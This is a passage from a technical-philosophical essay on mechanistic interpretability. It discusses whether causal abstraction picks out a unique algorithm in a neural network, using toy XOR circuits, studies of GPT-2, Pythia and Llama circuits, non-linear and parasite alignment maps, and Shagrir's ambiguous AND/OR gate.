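The formulas discard different information in their intermediate steps. The values of p and q are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they don't record which input was 1. The values of r and s do record that, but they are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Interventions can sometimes distinguish the formulas. For example, a network whose only internal values are r and s can't be using p and q, because r and s don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

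But consider this hand-built network, which answers yes if y is above 0.5:

n₁ = x₁

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

n₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = n₁ + n₂ − n₃

| x₁, x₂ | p, q | r, s | n₁, n₂, n₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

In every row, n₁ + n₂ equals p and n₃ equals q. So we can match p to the group {n₁, n₂} and q to n₃. The output is then p − q, which is above 0.5 only when p is 1 and q is 0, even if the two values come from different runs. Also in every row, n₁ − n₃ equals r and n₂ equals s. So we can match r to {n₁, n₃} and s to n₂ instead. The output is then r + s, which is above 0.5 whenever either is 1.

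The formulas (n₁ + n₂) − n₃ and (n₁ − n₃) + n₂ bracket the same sum differently. Both are constructive abstractions of the same three neurons, and both have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent.

These explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, since both the algorithm and its location differ. But their predictions don't conflict for any experiment. An account with one variable for each neuron predicts what happens after every swap, and both formulas follow from it. The explanations conflict only if each is supposed to give the only algorithm the network runs. Chalmers allowed for this when he said that a system can run several programs at once. Proponents of the causal view can still say that there is a fact about whether a network runs a given algorithm, but not that there is always just one algorithm at a given level of detail.

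### Conflict and redescription

Some of the explanations in the large totals differ even less than these two. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list a pair of XOR formulas that are assigned to the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. Two researchers would be giving the same explanation if one wrote 1 when a neuron's activation was high and called the neuron "at least one input is on", and the other wrote 0 for the same activation and called the neuron "both inputs are off".

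Each neuron that allows a swap like this doubles the number of readings, so one reading would become 64 in a circuit with six such neurons. If all 85 circuits had that many, and every swap had been counted as a new reading, merging the swapped versions would reduce the average from 536 readings to about eight, which is still more than one.

Other readings do conflict. The same appendix has a neuron that counts as a NAND gate ("not both") or a NOR gate ("neither"), depending on which activations we treat as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are on. With the threshold at 1.5 it computes NOR, and with the threshold at 0.5 it computes NAND. The two readings disagree whenever exactly one input is on. To help decide between them, we could set the activation to 1 and see whether the rest of the network responds as it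 does to 2 (NAND) or as it does to 0 (NOR). If it responds in some third way, both readings are wrong, and the neuron is better described as counting the inputs that are off.

So a large number of passing algorithms means little until someone sorts them by how much they differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal measure of how far apart two interpretations are, of the kind this sorting would need.

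### Preferring the simplest

Researchers generally regard smaller circuits as easier to interpret, so an obvious remedy is to keep only the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and give an example where each picks out a different circuit. Their toy network has six components and combines their values with XOR:

v₁ = x₂

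v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

Equal values cancel in pairs, so the network always outputs x₂. Each circuit below does so too.

| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Removing some one component breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any one component breaks it |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any set of components breaks it |
| v₁ | No working circuit has fewer components |

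The circuit v₁ copies x₂, while a second circuit, made of v₂ and v₄, recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁. The two circuits share no components. The first has fewer components, so we can choose it on grounds of simplicity. But a search that removes components one at a time could stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃, and a researcher might then conclude that all three are necessary.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right when a network has redundant connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse circuits as combinations of gates. If either of two connections is enough to activate the next component, the two form an OR gate, and the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one of them, no matter which. Ten such gates would therefore give 1,024 equally small circuits, although the network has just one mechanism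 with ten backups.

A better remedy here is to require completeness, which means that removing the circuit should also remove the behaviour. The circuit then has to contain both connections of every OR gate. If it must also reproduce the behaviour, it has to contain every connection of the AND gates, which need all their connections at once. Together, these requirements replace the 1,024 fragments with one larger circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, so some of the reported non-uniqueness may be of this harmless kind.

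Simplicity is also a poor way to choose between algorithms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of it: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. The two XOR formulas tie on the first measure, since each posits two intermediate variables, but their lengths depend on the notation. Written with "and", "or" and "not", "either but not both" takes four operations and "one without the other" takes five. If we count "and not" as one operation, each takes three, and "one without the other" uses fewer kinds of operation. Nothing about the three neurons gives us a reason to prefer either notation.

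Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small changes make them worse when accuracy and complexity are considered together. This helps guard against explanations that have been patched to save them. It doesn't help us choose between the two formulas, because changing any single gate in either one spoils the fit.

### Stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter forms of causal abstraction. Current practice could be stricter, since a high IIA supports a match on the input pairs that researchers tested but doesn't by itself establish a constructive abstraction (*PLOT*, 2026).

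Suppose two circuits pass through the same layer of the XOR network without sharing a neuron there, and each supposedly carries everything that determines the output. A strict test would rule out at least one of them. Researchers could give the first circuit its activations from a run on (1, 0) and the second its activations from a run on (1, 1). The output should be 1 if the first circuit controls it and 0 if the second does. At most one circuit can control the output while the whole network is running, even if each gives perfect answers when researchers switch everything else off.

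Strictness won't always leave one survivor, however, because both formulas pass the strict test in the three-neuron network. A test can also be strict about interventions and still too lenient about inputs. Suppose that a network's two inputs always have the same value, so that it only ever receives (0, 0) or (1, 1). It copies both and outputs the first copy:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

y = h₁

The second input, x₂, has no effect on the network's output. Suppose an algorithm reads one input, stores it and outputs the stored value, and that its input is matched to x₂ and its stored value to h₁. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ changes the network's output to 1, and the algorithm also predicts 1. The other three pairings of these two inputs work as well, so an explanation based on the wrong input has an IIA of 100 per cent. It fails only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the network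 outputs the first input and the algorithm predicts the second.

Any causal explanation could fail in this way. Given a network and an algorithm that fits it on some set of inputs, we can always build a second network that behaves identically on that set but differently on one further input, much as Kripke's sceptic builds quus. So every causal explanation needs some assumption about its inputs. This doesn't fully answer the puzzle, because even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the explanation is mistaken about what the output depends on.

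Another reply is to attach an explicit condition to the explanation, "provided that x₁ = x₂". Researchers need conditional explanations anyway, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes finding suitable conditions by separating the inputs on which an explanation survives interchange interventions from those on which it doesn't, then looking for what distinguishes them. But in the puzzle, the explanation never fails on the permitted inputs. Adding the condition makes every prediction correct without making x₂ a cause of anything.

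Someone with full access to the network can solve the puzzle by setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, even if no ordinary input does so, and seeing that the output follows x₁. There is a fact about which input matters, but the original test left it underdetermined because it never varied the inputs separately. This kind of underdetermination may be harder to overcome in a language model, where two properties of a text can be so closely connected that no natural sentence has one without the other.

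### From toy networks to language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so the follow-up studies find some good circuits and compare them. Most compare where a behaviour is located without assigning an algorithm to each circuit, so they test only part of the result from the toy models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "After Alice and Bob sat down, Bob handed the menu to", where the answer should be Alice. They searched repeatedly for circuits that do this, penalising each new search for reusing connections that an earlier one had found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the model's total, and shared only 96. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with the rest of the model switched off. Across 20 searches,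 the circuits had 11 connections in common.

The researchers conclude that the model has many competing mechanisms for the task and no essential core. The claim that there is no core is less secure. The 11 shared connections alone get more than 90 per cent of the examples right, and when the researchers excluded three of them from the search, they found no circuit that did the whole task well. After splitting the task in two according to the order of the names, they did find circuits that worked well without those three connections. The core therefore isn't necessary for every version of the task, but it seems important for handling both.

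The test was also fairly easy, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. The researchers used a different search method to compare this test with a harder one, in which a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6 per cent on the easier test to 34 per cent on the harder one. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that fewer explanations passed their tests when a network performed several tasks.

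*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that different circuits can be several descriptions of one explanation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. Although the circuits looked specialised, the connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal activations were also interchangeable between common and rare words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those networks.

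In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that the conflict is real, at least for the task with the names. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and obtained 7,561 usable results from GPT-2. The most common summary, at 41 per cent, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28 per cent, placed it in the late layers. Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right and found agreement barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

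That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for the largest. A circuit that chooses correctly between two names half the time is performing at chance, so it doesn't explain the behaviour. For the most accurate circuits, a low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different examples. The contradiction between early and late layers is more troubling, although a circuit with most of its connections in one part of a model doesn't rule out an important contribution from another part.

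The choice of unit also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples but are not specific to a task, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, comes closest to applying Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive method to real language models. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, three small models answer Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in each model and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was asked who the main character is. This changed the preferred answer to Simba. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all, and did the same for other two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the full group's activations changed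 the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

These subsets were much more common when the model only modestly favored the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it favored it more strongly (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when a small combined effect is enough to change the answer, many different groups of neurons can produce it. Some of the apparent conflict between circuits therefore comes from recording only whether the answer changed, and not how much each neuron contributed.

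## Which mappings from activations to algorithms should count

The rotation that revealed the comparison algorithm in a trained network was a fairly mild recoding of its activations. Stronger recodings make more algorithms fit. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted recodings, but they don't say which class is right. A small circuit of theirs shows how much this choice matters.

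### A circuit that skips a step

The circuit, called M*, compares two pairs and outputs 1 if they have the same relation. The earlier algorithm for this task checked the first pair (b₁), then the second (b₂), and then whether the results agreed. M* has different intermediate values:

d₁ = 1 if a₁ = a₂, and 0 otherwise

d₂ = 1 if the two pairs have the same relation, and 0 otherwise

c = d₂

The rule for d₂ takes all four inputs and produces the final answer in one step. No variable in M* records whether the second pair matches. But anyone who knows whether the first pair matches, and whether the two relations are the same, can work out the rest. So we can recode the two values:

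b₁ = d₁

b₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂, and 0 otherwise

| Input | d₁, d₂ in M* | b₁, b₂ after recoding | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The recoded values match those in the earlier algorithm, and they also behave correctly under interventions. Suppose we set b₁ to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0). The algorithm predicts an output of 0, because b₂ is still 1 and the two no longer agree. Changing only d₁ to 0 in M* would not change the output, since no later step uses d₁. But setting b₁ to 0 in the recoded variables while b₂ stays at 1 translates back into d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0, and the output is 0 as predicted. This works for every input and every setting of b₁ and b₂.

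The new value of d₂ is suspicious because we, not M*, calculated it from the altered d₁ when we translated back. That calculation is the algorithm's last step, so the recoding has supplied a piece of the algorithm that the circuit lacks.

Geiger and colleagues find nothing wrong with this explanation if a causal explanation only has to tell us what to change to get which result. It gives perfect control, and we can set either variable without disturbing the other. But they admit that if a child solved the puzzle the way M* does, we might not want to say that she had found the original algorithm, or that she represents whether the two faces wear the same expression. It is also hard to say which state of M* would be that representation. They suggest that it would have to be an operation on the circuit, since no set of its ordinary states has the right effects.

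### A proof that every algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* generalizes this trick. It proves that if researchers may use any invertible alignment map, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values the network produces on some input or after some earlier intervention, as most practical work does.

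| Assumption | What it requires | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Yes for texts and digital images, but not if an input can be any real number |
| Injectivity | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certainly for a transformer with random initial weights, but not for every network |
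| Surjectivity | In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, with no ties | It can fail for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| Matching order | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely if the network is large and the algorithm is reasonable |
| Competence | The network gives the right answer on every input | Only for networks that have mastered the task |

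The hand-built network for comparing two pairs fails the second of these demands, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set its whole first layer to 0. No recoding of that layer could therefore recover what the first object was.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many different activations occur in a layer, so each can have its own serial number. In the simplest version, the map replaces an activation with its serial number written in every coordinate. If the layer has three neurons, the activation for input 17 becomes (17, 17, 17). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so whichever coordinate we match to a variable of the algorithm, we can use it to look up the value that the variable should have.

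Swapping the first coordinate, with input 17 as the base and input 42 as the source, gives (42, 17, 17). No naturally occurring activation has this code, so we can choose which activation it translates back into. We first work out what the algorithm would output if this one variable came from input 42 and everything else from input 17. If the output is "yes", we need an activation that makes the network output "yes". The surjectivity assumption guarantees that one exists, and small enough changes to it won't alter the output, so there are infinitely many to choose from. We pick one that is not already in use. The spare coordinate is never swapped, so it preserves a record of the base input for later layers.

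After we have done this for every possible swap, all the interventions have the predicted effects, because we chose the translations so that they would. The network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and have some activation for each answer, because the map carries out the algorithm.

Chalmers noted that a similar trick could pass his own test only in a system that quickly became impossibly large. The theorem avoids this growth by treating each activation as a real number with infinitely many digits, which can store any amount of information. The theorem is therefore about a network's equations, not about a chip that rounds the values.

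Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as related to Putnam's argument about the rock, but stronger. They also find it useful, because the proof shows how to control a network by way of any suitable algorithm. They reply to the problem by accepting even unrestricted recoding as a minimal kind of implementation, while saying that most such implementations explain very little. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of the causal view's appeal. The view was attractive because it seemed that facts about implementation would determine which of several rival algorithms a network runs. In the minimal sense, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions runs all of them, so we have to choose between them by the standards for a good explanation.

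### What researchers could learn to fit

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore repeats the search for alignments with more flexible maps. It trains a reversible network, a neural network in which every step can be undone exactly, instead of a rotation. Adding layers to this network allows more complicated recodings.

They began with hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, they found, as the original work had, that the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. The original pattern, which had seemed to show where in the network the two comparisons are available, therefore depends on the decision to look only for linear codes.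 The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network.

The results on language models are more striking. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the menu. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. If they do, the algorithm outputs the second name, and if the order is reversed, it outputs the first. The researchers tested this algorithm on Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger sizes ever learn the task, yet the algorithm fitted all four with an IIA of 100 per cent before training, when their weights were still random.

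They also followed the largest model through its training. The model starts to succeed at the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began.

Untrained models fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these results. They make more sense given that IIA counts only runs with an intervention. A model with random weights still produces different activations for different sentences, and for either name, some activations will make the model output it. The map can presumably compute the right name from the mixture of activations it receives, then output an activation that makes the model produce that name. Nobody would conclude from this that the untrained model can track who gave what to whom.

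For one hierarchical equality algorithm, which stores the first object, every kind of map scored around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Under the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the network meets the assumptions. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers checked how well the map fitted its own training examples. It got over 99 per cent right when there were 1,000 examples, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1,280,000.

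So the map could memorise a short list but not a long one. The researchers ran 1,280,000 random inputs through the network and never found two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the information completely. But the information was now in very small differences between activations. In the third layer, the closest two activations that agreed about both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest two that disagreed. For the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two.

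Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the maps promised by the theorem are strikingly hard to find. That is true of this algorithm but not of the others, which the reversible networks fitted well. It is tempting to conclude that learnability is the missing criterion, because the one algorithm that the search couldn't fit is also one that the trained network probably doesn't use. The untrained Pythia models rule this out. There, a map was perfectly learnable although the model couldn't do the task by any method. (The same maps did badly on names that had not appeared in their training, which gives some support to those who would judge an interpretation by how well it generalises.)

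### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious restriction, which most researchers already observe, is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A linear map can only form weighted sums of the activations. This restriction would exclude the recoding of M*, because no weighted sum of d₁ and d₂ separates the cases where the two are equal from the cases where they differ. It would also exclude the serial numbers in the proof.

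A decent argument for favoring linear mappings is that the next layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs, so the network can easily use information available in that form. Information that only a ten-layer network can extract may be of no use to the network under study.

Linear maps have also worked well in practice. Geiger and colleagues list successful uses in research on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and board games, among other subjects. They point out that all of this work assumes that the relevant structure, if it exists, can be found by linear means. The successes therefore show that linear codes are common, but linear methods would miss nonlinear ones.

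Some networks use other codes. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, can learn to repeat it by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. An "A" in first place might add 1 unit along the "A" direction, and an "A" in second place 0.1 units. A sequence with "A" in both places then has 1.1 units along that direction, and no rotation can separate the two contributions. Researchers also found a non-linear code for the board in a language model trained on Othello games, but later work disputed whether the code had to be non-linear.

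Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Whether these count against linearity depends on the definition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* mentions a proposal by Olah and Jermyn that a linear feature may have several dimensions as long as it behaves properly when added and scaled, which would allow a circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a truly non-linear code in a large pretrained language model. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because researchers have seldom looked with tools that could find such a variable.

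A ban on non-linear maps would thus assume that networks store information linearly. That assumption might be reasonable for some features but not others, and the experiments researchers would naturally use to test it already rely on it.

### Simplicity, accuracy and naturalness

Another option is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Results from the largest Pythia model suggest that this would be informative, because simpler maps sufficed as the model learned the task. Early in training, only the deeper maps gave near-perfect scores. Later, maps with two layers or even one were enough, and by the end a linear map came close.

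But how much extra accuracy should justify adding one more layer? Interpretability researchers have had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network presumably already represented the variable, whereas a powerful probe may have learned to compute the variable itself. Some researchers wanted to correct for how much a probe can memorise. Others proposed reporting the whole trade-off between complexity and accuracy, measuring the length of the description that a probe needs, or finding structure without labels. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, nobody settled the question, and alignment maps have revived it.

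The researchers are inclined to trust the linear map because its scores followed the model's actual performance more closely than those of the complex maps did, but they say they cannot formally justify this inclination. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map too had learned some of the task.

An untrained network is a sensible control, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues used one when they introduced the rotation method. If a certain kind of map fits an algorithm perfectly to random weights, then a perfect fit to trained weights with the same kind of map is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This control can rule out some degrees of complexity as too high, but it doesn't identify the right one.

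The third proposal is to require the mapping to pick out natural parts of the network rather than gerrymandered ones. Geiger and colleagues mention this as a possible answer to triviality, but note that it needs support from outside their causal account, on which the strange mappings are as good as any. Lewis's version of naturalness had the problem that what is natural in physics may not be natural for a network. One could instead define naturalness by the operations that networks perform, which are weighted sums followed by simple rules, but a reversible network consists of those same operations. A ten-layer map would be unnatural only because it has too many of them, so we would still have to decide how much complexity to allow.

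### Parasite features

Some of the same group have since shown that restricting the maps to linear ones may not be enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that pass the usual causal tests by joining two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and the other changes the output when researchers shift the activations along it.

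They introduce the idea with an ordinary English language model, which writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and give it no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one. With made-up numbers, the relevant part might look like this:

g = −1 for a man and 1 for a woman (no later step uses it)

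n = −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one

verb = "are" if n is above 0, and "is" otherwise

Here is an invertible linear recoding of g and n, with the way back underneath:

u = g, v = n − 2g

g = u, n = v + 2u

For "The man", g and n are both −1, so u is −1 and v is 1. For "The woman", u is 1. If we copy that value of u into the run on "The man" and recode back, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and the model writes "are". The opposite swap makes n equal to −5, and the model writes "is". The gender neuron affects nothing in the original model, and the first swap changes the verb only because the recoding makes n depend on u. A researcher who saw only these two results might think that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

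This false algorithm is easy to rule out because when the base and the source are both about women, the swap changes nothing and the model writes "is", but the algorithm predicts "are". The risk of being misled is greater when the model already gives the answers that a false algorithm predicts.

A rotation is less prone to the problem, because it has to read and write along the same direction. The recoding above reads from g but writes to both g and n, and it doubles the change. With these numbers, any rotation can move n at most from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to change the verb. But if the extra neuron recorded −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, a rotation of 45 degrees would move n to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

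For linear maps in general, their main condition is a single inequality:

gap / spread > (largest value + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The gap is the distance from the steering threshold to the nearest ordinary activation, and the largest value is the furthest that any ordinary activation lies along the steering direction. Along the direction that distinguishes the classes, the spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class, and each class lies at least the margin away from zero on its own side. The right-hand side is the amplification a map needs to push every activation across the threshold when the two inputs belong to different classes. The left-hand side is the most amplification it can apply before differences within a class also start to push activations across. If the left-hand side is larger, a suitable map exists. The researchers expect this to happen often,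 because networks tend to cluster their activations by the features of the input.

They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, with strong effects in many layers. Unlike the second result, this one is harmless, because no linguist would believe that the model works this way.

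Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggested that models might add by computing a "carry the 1" variable, which is on for 27 + 64 and off for 18 + 11. If the model uses this variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find such a variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked very well.

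Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this apparent discovery. When they moved activations to every part of the two-dimensional space that the map had found, one diagonal distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, while moving along the other, at right angles to it, changed the answer by 10. In a genuine case, agreement in number between subject and verb, each input by contrast lay in the region that produced its own output. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional space, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is suggestive, though language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

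The third reason is the most convincing. The researchers found that the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. If an absurd algorithm that carries a 7 fits this well, the good fit of the sensible one is very weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama might still have one, stored in a non-linear form.

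In a further experiment, the map made the model label a review positive or negative according to whether it was about food or entertainment, regardless of the adjectives in it. On words the map had not been trained on, the intervention made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

The definition of a parasite is imprecise. It requires the two directions to be "causally independent" in the network's normal operation, a phrase the researchers say they use informally. They offer two signs of independence: that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data, or that moving along one does not affect the other's boundary. We know from English grammar that gender and verbs are unrelated. With carrying, the dispute is over whether the model connects the two directions, so applying the label "parasite" can't settle it. The test with the numbers from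 1 to 9 is valuable because it doesn't presuppose an answer.

### Dormant pathways

Parasite features have a well-known precedent in the work of Makelov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that intervening on a direction in activation space can produce an "interpretability illusion". Their case also involves two directions: one that distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output, and a dormant one that doesn't vary with the inputs but would change the output if something activated it. Intervening along a direction between the two copies a difference from the first and thereby activates the second.

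In a reply, Wu and colleagues denied that this has to be an illusion. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues objected to the interventions because they use a part of the activations that has no effect downstream, and Wu and colleagues answered that a genuine representation may overlap with such a part. Atticus Geiger, whose work on causal abstraction both sides build on, co-wrote both the Makelov paper and the reply.

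Two small examples show that both sides have a point. Suppose that a network stores a variable, which is either −1 or 1, in two neurons at once, and that the next layer uses only the second:

genuine: (−1, −1) or (1, 1)

The natural direction for this variable lies halfway between the neurons. An intervention along it also changes the first neuron, which has no effect on anything, but that is no reason to distrust it. Now suppose that only the first neuron varies:

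dormant: (−1, 0) or (1, 0)

If we intervene along the same halfway direction, with −1 as the base and 1 as the source, the activations become (0, 1). The output may well change, but only because the second neuron now has a value that no input ever gives it. We should therefore judge the mapping by whether the part that drives the output carries the variable in ordinary runs, which we can check by observing that part, and not by whether the network contains an idle neuron.

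A check for abnormal activations can miss parasite features. In the verb example, the direction for singular and plural is always active because it responds to the number of the subject. The intervention may therefore put the network in a state that it often reaches on its own, though not from sentences like this one. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case of theirs, and attribute the fault to the false connection between the two directions rather than to the use of an idle or dormant one.

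A better check is to test the same kind of map on algorithms it should not fit, such as one with a carry that adds 7, and on networks that cannot be running any relevant algorithm, such as untrained ones. The original result on hierarchical equality does well on this check, since rotations fitted neither the rival algorithm that remembers the first object nor small untrained networks. The claim that Llama carries the 1 does badly, although the interventions behind it were almost as accurate.

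## The view that training, environment and use fix what a feature represents

Two people can agree about every cause and effect inside a device and still disagree about what it computes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) uses the example of a single electronic gate to argue that what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. If he is right, defenders of the causal view need a theory of content before they can say which algorithm a network runs.

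### A gate that computes AND or OR

The gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be high (7 to 10 volts), medium (4 to 6) or low (0 to 3). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
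| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

It is an AND gate under the first grouping, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate under the second, outputting 1 when at least one input is 1.

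Putnam's argument about the rock relied on grouping unrelated physical states. Here both groupings put neighbouring voltages together and hold for every possible input, so they meet the conditions that the rock failed. The ambiguity also extends to larger machines. Shagrir describes a second gate that computes XOR on the first grouping and OR on the second. If both gates receive the same two inputs, the pair adds binary digits on the first grouping but is just two OR gates on the second. For example, to add 1 + 1 on the first grouping, the AND gate gives 1 and the XOR gate gives 0, making 10, which is binary for two.

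Suppose someone uses the pair for addition. Shagrir thinks we would call it an adder and say that it computes the same thing as an ordinary adder with only two voltage bands. If someone else later gives it a job in which medium and high voltages mean the same, it will compute two ORs, although its circuitry hasn't changed. The voltages behave identically in both jobs, so they can't determine which grouping applies. Shagrir concludes that content determines it. The particular contents matter little, since replacing zero and one with apples and oranges wouldn't change the computation, but it does matter which voltages have the same content.

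Joe Dewhurst replies that the first three columns of the table describe the whole computation, so there is nothing to select. He treats whether we call it AND or OR as a separate question. Dimitri Coelho Mollo largely agrees, but he would replace the voltages with neutral letters so that a gate made of something else could compute the same thing. Shagrir objects that these views count too few devices as equivalent. A gate with two voltage bands and a gate with three would never compute the same thing, even if both served as AND gates in sensors that did the same job. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence. Dewhurst admits that his view, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical devices ever compute the same thing, and suggests asking experts which differences matter.

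Gualtiero Piccinini would look at what the gate controls. If a high output moves an arm and the other outputs don't, the gate computes AND. But suppose a medium output turns out to move the arm slightly. We then have to decide whether a slight movement counts as a movement, which is the original question again.

Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo are right that anyone with the three-band table can predict everything the gate does. But when we say the gate computes AND, we add something to the table, because we treat medium voltages as equivalent to low ones. Claims in interpretability usually go beyond the activations in a similar way. Shagrir assumes that the voltages have contents, so his argument doesn't explain what could give a voltage, or an activation, its content.

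### Information, causes and selection

A theory of content should explain why a thought is about blossoms forming rather than the sun shining, pigs flying or nothing at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* puts it. The simplest theories appeal to information. A state X carries information about a condition Y if knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other, and the usual measure is:

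I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

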